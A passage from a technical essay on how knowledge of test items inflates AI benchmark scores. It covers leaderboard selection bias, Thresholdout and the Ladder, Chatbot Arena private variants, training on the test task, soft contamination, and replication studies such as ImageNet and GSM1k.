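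That zero does not apply to new tasks. In Steinke and Zakynthinou's theorem, the algorithm sees only the drawn items, so the undrawn "ghost" items are new to it and can represent the whole population. A developer who has seen the pool has seen the undrawn items too. The same mathematics then limits only the gap between drawn and undrawn items, and the 13.5-point gap between the pool and unseen tasks remains.

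### Picking the best score

A developer can learn about a sample of test items from scores alone. Suppose a team has 100 equally good models, tests them all on the same 500 items and publishes the highest score. If the models' errors are independent and roughly normal, the winner's score is on average 2.5 standard errors, or 5.6 points, above its true pass rate. Russo and Zou's upper bound on this average gap is close to that, at $\sqrt{2\ln 100}$, or 3.0 standard errors. The bound uses $\ln 100$ because each model is equally likely to win, so the choice of winner carries $\ln 100$ nats, or 6.6 bits, of information about the scores.

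A less selective analyst might pick at random from the top ten of 100 results. This choice depends less on luck in the scores, so the bound falls to 2.1 standard errors. The actual average is about 1.7.

Real models tend to fail on the same items, which reduces the gain. If the models' item scores have a correlation of $r$, the gain is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. At a correlation of 0.5, the best of 100 gains about 4.0 points instead of 5.6. The gain also shrinks if the models differ in quality. A model that is 20 points better than the rest will win on almost any draw, so its win provides almost no information about the particular draw used.

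A developer who combines models can do better than one who picks the best. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine learning competitions that works this way. A participant submits many random answer sheets, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes their majority vote on each question. Each sheet kept agrees with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 100 sheets and 500 true/false questions, the combined sheet would score about 60%, compared with 55.6% for the best single sheet. The bias from this attack grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the bias from picking the best sheet grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number.

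Few developers would submit random answers. But a team that tries hundreds of small changes to a model and keeps each one that raises the benchmark score is doing something similar, perhaps unintentionally.

### A holdout set that can survive reuse

Dwork and colleagues showed how much bias this kind of selection can cause. They generated data with 10,000 attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. They put 10,000 cases in a training set and 10,000 in a holdout set, then built a classifier in three steps:

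1. For each attribute, calculate its correlation with the label in the training set and in the holdout set.
2. Keep the attributes whose two correlations have the same sign and are both at least one standard deviation from zero. From these, select the 500 with the largest training correlations.
3. Let the selected attributes vote on each case, with the signs of their correlations deciding which way each one counts.

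The classifier's accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%. The standard error for 10,000 cases is 0.5 points, so the score was at least 26 standard errors too high. The analyst had used the holdout set only to check that each correlation also appeared in data kept out of training, which looks like a sensible precaution. But about 3,200 attributes passed the training part of the check by chance, and the analyst used the holdout set to get a yes or no for each. Those answers contain about 2,000 bits of information, which limits the bias to at most 26 points. The actual bias was about half of that.

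Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, lets the analyst use the holdout set only through a program. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a classifier's accuracy, and the program calculates its average on the training and holdout sets. If the averages differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the training average, and the analyst learns only that the sets roughly agree. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout average with random noise added. It stops answering after a fixed number of these noisy answers. The threshold is also slightly random, which makes it hard to work out the exact holdout average by submitting many similar queries.

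The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee that changing any single item in the holdout set would barely change the probability of any answer. If no item has much influence on the answers, the analyst can't fit a model closely to those particular items. The number of queries can then grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

In the experiment, Dwork and colleagues set Thresholdout's threshold to 0.04. The reported accuracy stayed within about 4 percentage points of the true accuracy, and the classifier no longer overfitted the holdout set. In a second experiment, where 20 of the attributes were weakly related to the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout.

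They also give a simpler argument, based on the length of the message that the analyst receives. Suppose that for any model fixed in advance, the chance of a misleading holdout score is at most $\beta$. If everything the analyst learns about the holdout set fits into $k$ bits, there are at most $2^k$ possible messages, and each leads the analyst to build one particular model. The chance that the holdout set is misleading for at least one of these models is at most

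$$2^k \beta$$

On 500 items, the chance that a fixed model scores more than 10 points too high is at most $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. If the developer chooses the model after receiving a ten-bit message about the items, the limit is 1,024 times larger, or 4.6%.

SparseValidate, a second program from Dwork and colleagues, applies this argument to checks with yes/no answers. A thousand such answers could carry 1,000 bits. But if the program stops after five failures, there are only about $8 \times 10^{12}$ possible sequences of answers, or about 43 bits. Analysts can therefore safely run many checks if they expect nearly all to pass.

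### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt adapted the same idea to competition leaderboards. Their method, the Ladder, compares each submission's score with the participant's previous best. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise, the leaderboard keeps showing the previous best. With a margin of 2 points, the displayed score can improve at most about 50 times, however many submissions the participant makes.

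"The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" proves that, under its Ladder method, the error in the best score grows at most in proportion to $(\ln k/n)^{1/3}$ for $k$ submissions and $n$ test items, apart from minor terms. On an ordinary leaderboard, the majority-vote attack produces an error proportional to $(k/n)^{1/2}$. No leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than about $(\ln k/n)^{1/2}$, so the Ladder may not be the best possible method. Using it to recalculate the leaderboard of a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions changed the top ten only slightly. Because little overfitting had occurred in that competition, the result showed that the Ladder does no harm to an honest ranking, but its protection was tested only by the simulated attack.

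Blum and Hardt suggest that the Ladder may also explain why reusing a test set often causes little trouble. Researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are already roughly following the Ladder.

Holding several accounts weakens the protection. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

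### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores, on a scale where a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of decided contests. Users keep submitting new prompts, so there is no fixed test to memorize, but a company can still enter several models and choose among them.

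Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies were testing model variants privately. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, just before Meta released Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks. The operators let companies withhold the scores of variants they didn't release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

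To measure the effect of luck, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. They also simulated picking the best of many variants, but report inconsistent gains of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

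In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulated gain depends on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily, and puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also says that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between them was ordinary noise.

Both sides are partly right about the identical copies. The intervals were roughly 21 points either way, which implies standard errors of about 11 points if they are 95% intervals, so a 17-point gap between identical models is unremarkable. But a company that picks the best of several scores benefits from this noise. With standard errors of that size, the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 22 points by luck.

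LMArena's smaller figure is also plausible, because it assumes more votes. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good models would gain about 14. If some variants are better than others, part of the winner's lead reflects a real difference in quality and the bias is smaller. The simulation doesn't show how large the bias was for Meta, since that depends on the number of votes and on how much its variants differed.

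LMArena adds that the bias disappears as new votes arrive, which can't happen on a fixed benchmark. If a company had tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena planned to label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after release. But if the score still includes votes from before release, the bias only shrinks. With 3,000 votes before release and 2,000 after, 60% of it would remain. Using only the new votes would remove it at once.

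Singh and colleagues want the operators to publish every variant's score and to limit how many variants a company can test, for example to three at a time. The best of three equally good variants gains about 0.85 standard errors, compared with 2.0 for the best of 27. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated privilege for a few companies, while LMArena says its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any company can test as many variants as its capacity allows.

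Private variants also give a company more of the users' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. To test the value of such data, the researchers trained three versions of a model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the Arena, the versions beat a rival model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, fell slightly, from 66.5% without Arena data to 64.4% and 65.9% with it.

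LMArena points out that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment doesn't measure success with the Arena's human voters. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but not to the general concern. If repeated prompts were as rare on ArenaHard as between those two months, they could explain only a small part of a 26-point gain. Most of the gain would have to come from learning what Arena prompts are like and which answers win.

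### Limits of the information bounds

These bounds describe the worst case, and real developers may use leaked information far less efficiently. In the earlier example, a developer obtained 120 items from a 400-item test that an evaluator had drawn from a pool of 10,000. Knowing those items gives the developer about 585 bits of information about the draw. The bound for that much information is 71 points, but training on the items raised the score only 13 points above the pool's pass rate. The fact that a developer had a lot of information about the draw therefore doesn't show that the score is badly wrong.

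The bounds on average bias also don't determine how often a confidence interval contains the true pass rate. For example, developers get an average of ten bits of information about a 500-item test if 361 bits leak in one evaluation in 36 and none leak in the others. Even if every interval from a leaked test is wrong, about 92% of all the intervals contain the true rate. Developers also get ten bits if an insider sends them the number of the best of 1,024 answer sheets for every evaluation, but then almost none of the intervals contain the true rate. Dwork and colleagues note that mutual information is an average, so it can't guarantee that bad outcomes are rare, whereas a limit on message length can because it applies to every evaluation.

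The greatest practical difficulty is that outsiders can't observe how much information the model carries about the test items. That depends on how the model would have differed if the evaluator had drawn other items, and an outsider sees only one model and one draw. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019) acknowledge in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* that earlier bounds are hard to compute. Their own bound uses the information the model carries about each item separately, which they say is easy to estimate. But someone who can't repeat the training on other draws has little to estimate it from.

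An organizer who keeps the items secret controls what developers learn about them and can count it in bits. A full score on a 500-item test has 501 possible values, or about 9 bits, so 100 scores could carry nearly 900 bits, which is too many for the bound to be useful. If the organizer instead gives a developer only ten pass/fail answers, they carry at most ten bits. By the message-length argument, an interval of 10.3 points either side of the final score would then contain the true pass rate at least 95% of the time, compared with 4.4 points either side if the developer had received no feedback. This holds only if the answers are the developer's sole source of information about the items.

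## Predictable kinds of item

A developer can prepare for a test by knowing what kind of item to expect, without knowing which items the evaluator will draw. For example, the format may be public, the questions may come from a competition with decades of past papers, or a program may generate them from templates. If the draw is random and the developer knows only the kind of item, the independence condition holds, so the pass rate and its standard error are valid for the class of items that the evaluator draws from. The score can still mislead a reader who takes it as a measure of anything broader than that class.

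### Too much of one kind

Suppose an ability covers many kinds of task, and one kind that improves readily with practice makes up 20% of it. Items of that kind are easy to write and mark, so they make up 80% of the large pool from which an evaluator draws a 400-item test. A model initially gets 50% of every kind right. Its developer has never seen the pool but knows the style, so it writes thousands of similar practice problems and trains the model on them. The model now gets 90% of the practised kind right and still 50% of everything else.

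The model's expected score on the test is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5$, or 82%. Its pass rate over the whole ability is $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.5$, or 58%. At the expected score, the formula gives a standard error of 1.9 points and a 95% interval from 78.2% to 85.8%. About 95% of such intervals contain the pool's rate of 82%, and almost none contain the whole-ability rate of 58%.

Let $q$ be the practised kind's share of the pool and $w$ its share of the ability, and let $a$ and $b$ be the model's pass rates on the practised kind and on the rest. Then

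$$\text{expected score} - \text{pass rate over the ability} = (q-w)(a-b)$$

Being able to predict the kind of item therefore doesn't make the score misleading by itself. If the practised kind made up 20% of the pool too, practice would raise both the score and the wider pass rate by 8 points. In the example, it raises the score by 32 points and the wider pass rate by 8, so only a quarter of the score's improvement reflects improvement in the whole ability.

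An evaluator who knows both shares can weight the two kinds of item in proportion to how often they occur in the ability. With 320 practised items and 80 others, the weighted estimate averages 58%, the correct value, but its standard error is 4.5 points because the 80 other items now carry four-fifths of the weight. Weighting also requires someone to have divided the ability into kinds and measured their shares, which brings back the reference class problem.

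### Score inflation in schools

Schools had this problem long before developers of language models did. It is called score inflation when test scores rise by more than students' command of the subject. In 1991, the education researcher Daniel Koretz and colleagues published evidence of it from a large US school district that had replaced its standardized test. The third-graders' average in mathematics fell by about half a school year when the district introduced the new test, then recovered within a few years. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of students, who scored about half a school year lower than students had when it was the official test. Most of the recovery therefore seems to have been specific to the new test.

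That design leaves two explanations open. Districts at the time often used the same test form for years, so teachers could have known the actual questions as well as the kinds of question. Phelps, in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, blames lax test security for score inflation, regardless of the test's stakes. If that is right, the independence condition failed, and a secure test with new questions each year would have fixed the problem. If teachers were instead preparing students for familiar kinds of question, new questions of the same kinds would have inflated the scores just as much.

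Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *“Teaching to the Test” in the NCLB Era*, provide evidence for the second explanation. They analysed item-level results from three states' mathematics and English tests under No Child Left Behind, the law that held US schools accountable for annual test scores. Each item tested a "standard", one of the skills listed in the state's curriculum. A few standards made up much of the test year after year, while others never appeared. Students did better on items testing standards that had made up a larger part of earlier tests, which suggests that teachers had concentrated on those standards.

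Examiners may also favour skills that schools would have taught most thoroughly anyway, so the pattern doesn't prove that teachers were responding to the test. Whatever the cause, if a test over-represents the skills that students know best, then $q > w$ and $a > b$, and the average score overstates their command of the curriculum.

Preparing for a test can also be good teaching. In *Does test preparation mean low quality instruction*, Blazar and Pollard (2017) contrast Koretz's worry that teachers will neglect the rest of the subject with the argument that aligning lessons with a rigorous test could improve them, particularly if its tasks resemble those students will meet outside school. In the notation above, such a test has $q$ close to $w$.

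### Lazear on announcing the test

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, argues that keeping a test's content secret to stop students from learning only what it covers can backfire. He compares this to deterring speeding when the police can watch only part of a road. If they announce which part, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If they keep it secret, drivers weigh the benefit of speeding against the average risk of a fine. They slow down everywhere if that risk is high enough, but otherwise they speed on the whole road.

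The same logic applies to a curriculum of 100 topics and a test that covers 20 of them, where a student gets a reward worth 10 for each tested topic they have learned. If the list of tested topics is secret, each topic has a one-in-five chance of being on it, so learning a topic is worth 2 on average. If the list is public, learning any of the 20 tested topics is worth 10 and learning any of the other 80 is worth nothing.

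| Cost of learning one topic | Topics learned if the list is secret | Topics learned if the list is public |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 |

If the list is announced, the first student learns 80 fewer topics and the second learns 20 more. Lazear therefore recommends announcing the exact requirements to students who find learning difficult and setting a vaguer standard for more able ones.

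Lazear wants people to learn, which can conflict with measuring what they know. The second student scores 100% while knowing a fifth of the curriculum if the list is public, but scores zero and knows nothing if it is secret. The secret list therefore gives an accurate score but leaves the student worse off. Emphasizing the same standards on state tests every year comes close to publishing the list, even if nobody intended to.

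### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) introduced the term "training on the test task" for language models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. The term covers any use of knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training, as distinct from training on the test data. For example, a developer might mix question-and-answer exercises into the training text, or choose the data mixture that produces the best benchmark scores.

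They compared 56 base models, meaning models that have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. The models ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. To allow for differences in computing power, they fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computation used in pretraining, $c_e$ is the point at which scores start to rise above the chance level $r$, and $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead for the same computation. They chose the date because developers' reports began to mention such practices in late 2023.

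Newer models led older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. On both benchmarks the lead shrank to 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. As a check, they gave the practice material only to older models, which then outscored the same models without it by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 points on GSM8K. Those leads also disappeared when every model received the material.

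They also compared two formats. In a multiple-choice prompt, the model sees all the options and picks one. In a cloze evaluation, it sees only the question, and the evaluator checks which option the model rates as the most likely continuation. The table shows how much newer and older models differ, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Cloze | Multiple choice, after equal practice |
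|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 12.0 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 11.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The newer models were better at multiple choice but not clearly more knowledgeable. Memorized answers probably do not explain this, because the lead on ARC and HellaSwag appeared only when the researchers changed the format. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so its standard error is at most about 0.4 points. This fairly estimates the sampling error for multiple-choice questions like MMLU's, but it does not account for the possibility that a 7-point lead has little to do with knowledge.

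The choice of practice material can also affect the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by over 16 points depending on the dataset. They propose practising on the benchmark's own questions instead. The model first practises on one question with its answer, then on the rest without an answer key, where it earns a reward whenever its answer matches the one it gives most often.

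In published results, several fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, scored an average of 27 points above the base model. After Wang and Heckel gave all of them this practice, the gap almost disappeared, though versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, stayed ahead.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are really gains in familiarity with the task, but their evidence better supports a weaker claim. The practice is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so the base model may have learned during it what the other versions had learned earlier. The fine-tuned models' lead would then take little training to reproduce, but it could still be a lead in reasoning. Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by practising on half of MATH500 and testing on the other half, and accuracy was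 nearly the same on both. This makes memorization unlikely but can't distinguish familiarity with such problems from greater mathematical ability.

### Soft contamination

A developer may also train on practice problems by accident, because web text and synthetic data contain many of them. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for "semantic duplicates" of test items, which are training examples with different wording but the same underlying problem. Learning to solve such an example is enough to solve the test item, and training on these duplicates is called soft contamination.

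Researchers searched the training data of the language model Olmo 3, which its developers publish. The search covered about 260 gigabytes, including all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the pretraining text. A program found the passages closest in meaning to each test item, and a language model judged whether they were duplicates. Every item in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

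The CodeForces figure is less certain than the MBPP one. In a check of 190 pairs, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. At that rate, 100 candidates with no true duplicate would nearly always produce at least one false match, so the CodeForces figure depends heavily on the second pass, in which a stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs. For MBPP, about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates, which is too many for false matches to explain.

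To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half and tested it on both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark. For MuSR, a set of questions about long stories such as murder mysteries, this was another mystery benchmark, TrueDetective, and for MBPP it was HumanEval. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes one of several MuSR variants.

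| Fine-tuning | Duplicated half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: none | n/a | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR: semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| MBPP: none | n/a | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP: exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP: semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, scores on both halves of the benchmark rose by about 22 points. An auditor comparing the halves would find no difference and might conclude that the score was uncontaminated. Training on passages that resembled MuSR items but weren't duplicates barely changed the score, so a shared topic wasn't enough to raise it. On ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, however, semantic duplicates hardly helped, and one heavily altered set lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

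In a further experiment with a more realistic proportion of duplicates, the researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with duplicates of MuSR items, four for each item in one half of the benchmark. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other half was higher than with clean data by 11.4 points for Olmo 3 and Qwen3.5-9B and by 9.9 points for Qwen3-8B. Part of Olmo 3's difference arose because its accuracy with clean data fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. The researchers based the proportion on the estimated rate for MBPP because Olmo 3's data contained no natural duplicates of MuSR, so the result applies to a benchmark with as many duplicates in the training data as MBPP.

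Some developers now screen training data for more than matching words. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact overlap, near-duplicates and similar meaning. This check can find disguised copies of particular items, but a training set could pass it even if every task were practice in the benchmark's format.

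### Practice and capability

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that training on the test task is "not a malpractice". They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared for the thin air. The organizers didn't ban altitude training, and it became standard practice. The researchers doubt that anyone could prevent or reliably detect training on the test task in language models, so they would give every model the same preparation before testing it.

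Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a stronger defence as an objection to their own work. Developers may be trying to include every common task in training, and if they succeed, it may hardly matter in practice whether models can generalize beyond those tasks. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this point but reply that developers should then say openly that they have departed from the usual separation of training and test data. They add that even perfect performance on variations of familiar problems may not be the same as handling new ones.

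In the opening example, the two sides can agree on every number because they have different target populations in mind. Those who defend targeted practice are thinking of work with the same mix of tasks as the pool, where 80% are of the practised kind. A company with such work should expect the model to get 82% right, and how the model learned makes no difference to the company. Those who say that targeted practice invalidates the inference from sample to ability are thinking of work with the same mix as the wider ability, for which a company should expect 58%.

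Evidence can't decide which population a reader should care about, but it can show how much the choice matters. The example assumed that practice on one kind of item did nothing for the others. Suppose instead that each point gained on the practised kind brings $t$ points on the rest. If practice raises the practised kind by $g$ points, the score rises by $g(q + (1-q)t)$ and the pass rate over the whole ability by $g(w + (1-w)t)$. With the earlier numbers:

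| Transfer ($t$) | Test score | Pass rate over the ability | Share of the score gain that is real for the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 58% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 66% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 74% | 67% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 100% |

At full transfer, the dispute has no practical consequences, because practising the test is as good as practising everything. Few measurements of transfer exist, and they are hard to interpret. *DUET* (2025) compares versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on different material. The version trained on GSM8K scored 15.7 points higher on GSM8K than one trained on Wikipedia text, and 2.7 to 4.4 points higher on tests of truthfulness, medicine and general knowledge. Dividing these smaller gains by the GSM8K gain gives $t$ between about 0.17 and 0.28. But none of the other tests covers mathematics, so the comparison gives little idea of how much practice on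 grade-school word problems helps with the rest of mathematics.

How far training transfers to other tasks can also be hard to predict. In *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to find a 2 among many 5s in a picture. The model also got better at finding a T among Ls, but not at a version of the original task that required attention to both shape and colour.

The soft-contamination study shows why the choice of related benchmark matters. Olmo 3's score on TrueDetective stayed flat after training on MuSR duplicates, but it was already near the 24% expected from guessing. A model scoring near chance may show no gain even if its reasoning has improved. On HumanEval, the version trained on MBPP duplicates gained 11.7 points, more than it gained on MBPP itself, though the size of that gain is uncertain because each score has a standard error of about 4 points. Both benchmarks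 consist of short Python functions, so readers could count the gain either as transfer to programming or as more practice at the same kind of item. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a related benchmark on which the model scores well above chance.

*GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, tests whether agents improve with experience. Each of its 24 groups has five training tasks and five test tasks in the same simulated business. The training tasks each demonstrate some of the rules, and the test tasks combine those rules in new ways. An agent could improve just by copying a template if the training tasks demonstrated the whole test procedure, while a lack of improvement would be uninformative if they were unrelated to the test, because the agent would have nothing useful to learn. *GDPevo* therefore specifies in advance which scored points depend on the training tasks,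 what knowledge should carry over and what changes at test time.

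## Measured gaps between seen and fresh items

If a developer's knowledge of the items raised a model's score, the model should do worse on items the developer couldn't have known. An evaluator can check this by making new items the same way as the old ones, running the model on both sets with the same settings, and taking the difference in pass rates. The new items must be fresh, meaning they influenced neither the model nor how the developer set it up.

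### What the comparison can detect

The two sets contain different items, so their sampling errors are independent and the standard error of the gap is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2 + \mathrm{SE}_2^2}$$

With 500 items in each set and pass rates near 50%, the standard error is 2.2 points for each score and 3.2 points for the gap between them. The measured gap is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 6.2 points. But a true gap of 6.2 points would give a significant result only about half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 8.9 points. At pass rates near 90%, the significance threshold is 3.7 points, and the true gap needed for an 80% chance of detection is 5.3 points.

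These gaps are large compared with the bias that matters. In the earlier examples, memorizing an item raised its expected score by 45 points. At that rate, a developer whose model memorized 50 of the 500 old items would gain 4.5 points, or two published standard errors, and the comparison would detect this only about 30% of the time. Detecting a bias of 2.5 points 80% of the time would take about 6,300 items in each set. Adding only old items doesn't help much, because the standard error from 500 fresh items is still 2.2 points.

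An evaluator can check whether the new items are harder by giving both the old and new items to a control model that can't have seen the old ones. If the suspect model's score drops 9 points on the new items and the control's drops 5, the new items are probably harder, and only the other 4 points need explaining. This assumes that harder items lower both models' scores by the same number of points. Miller's method of comparing scores item by item can't be used here because no item is in both sets.

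### Other causes of a gap

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues divided the gap into three parts in the 2019 ImageNet study mentioned earlier, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* In terms of pass rates, with $\mu$ for the rate in the population each set represents, their division is

$$\bar{s}_{\text{old}} - \bar{s}_{\text{new}} = (\bar{s}_{\text{old}} - \mu_{\text{old}}) + (\mu_{\text{old}} - \mu_{\text{new}}) + (\mu_{\text{new}} - \bar{s}_{\text{new}})$$

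The first part, the adaptivity gap, includes whatever the model gained by fitting the particular old items. The second, the distribution gap, comes from the difference between the old and new item populations. The third is sampling error from drawing the new items. The standard error of the gap covers only sampling error, so a significant result could come from either of the other two parts.

A distribution gap can arise because the new items are harder or come from a different source. Wrong answer keys also lower the score on new items. If 5% of the new keys are wrong and the model would otherwise get 90% right, it loses 4.5 points. New items are especially likely to have wrong keys because fewer people have had time to find the errors.

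Test settings can also differ. Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks independently of developers, compared scaffolds, the software through which a model uses tools and carries out a task. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, switching scaffolds moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. By comparison, the standard error for 500 tasks is 1.8 points at a pass rate of 80%. On GPQA-Diamond, an open model's average ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the prompt and temperature, a difference that wasn't statistically significant with only 198 questions.

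### New photographs

Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which researchers had tuned models against for almost ten years. The team used the original image sources and labelling instructions to produce 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. On the new images, scores fell by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points for ImageNet.

| Model | Original score | New score | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
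|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, an early neural network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 points | 1.0 |
| ImageNet, best | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points | 0.5 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points | 0.5 |

The best ImageNet score on the original images had a standard error of about 0.2 points, so the drop on the new images was more than 50 times that standard error.

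The latest models' scores dropped least on the new images. If the drops had come from years of tuning to the old images, these models should have dropped furthest, because they had the most tuning behind them. Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 images went with 1.7 extra points on the new ones, and each extra point on the old ImageNet images went with 1.1. The order of the models also hardly changed, and none of the eight ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues list in their main results moved more than three places. A preliminary version of the work, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), had already found smaller drops for newer models.

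Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest images from their candidate pool.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the difference to how the team had matched the two sets. One measure of an image's quality is its selection frequency, the share of annotators who agree that the label matches the image. Because this share is estimated from a limited number of people, choosing images with a high measured frequency admits some that scored high by chance and have a lower true frequency. After remeasuring the frequencies and correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues could account for all but 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop.

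A careful replication produced a gap of over 20 standard errors, and tuning did not cause most of it. This is good evidence that reusing a test set can do less harm than the worst-case bounds allow. It is weaker evidence about language models, because researchers tuned the image classifiers by looking at their scores, whereas a language model may have trained on the test items and their answers.

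### New arithmetic problems

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI applied the same design to GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The writers saw three GSM8K examples at a time and aimed for a set number of solution steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed.

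The worst models scored 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so the standard error of a score on it is at most 1.4 points. The standard error of the gap is at most 2.0 points, so the 8-point drop is at least four standard errors. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did better on the old problems, whatever its size. Leading models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems.

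Harder problems don't seem to explain the drops. Annotators who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. With so few people, this test could have missed a difference even if the new problems took about a tenth longer to solve. The leading models are a better control, because harder problems should have lowered their scores too, though perhaps by less.

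Zhang and colleagues also calculated how likely each model was to generate the GSM8K test problems word for word. Models that were more likely to do so tended to have larger gaps (Spearman's $r^2$ was 0.36). This points to memorization but leaves most of the variation between models unexplained. Training on similar problems may account for some of the rest.

A leading model with no gap may still have trained on the old problems, if it could have solved nearly all of them without that training. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and they doubt that its developer kept test problems out of the training data for that model only. They also found that Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, so it could do arithmetic even though its published score was too high.

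Test items don't stay fresh for long. To test closed models, Scale AI had to send the problems to the developers' servers, so it held a few back in case the rest leaked. It also committed to publishing the whole set by June 2025.

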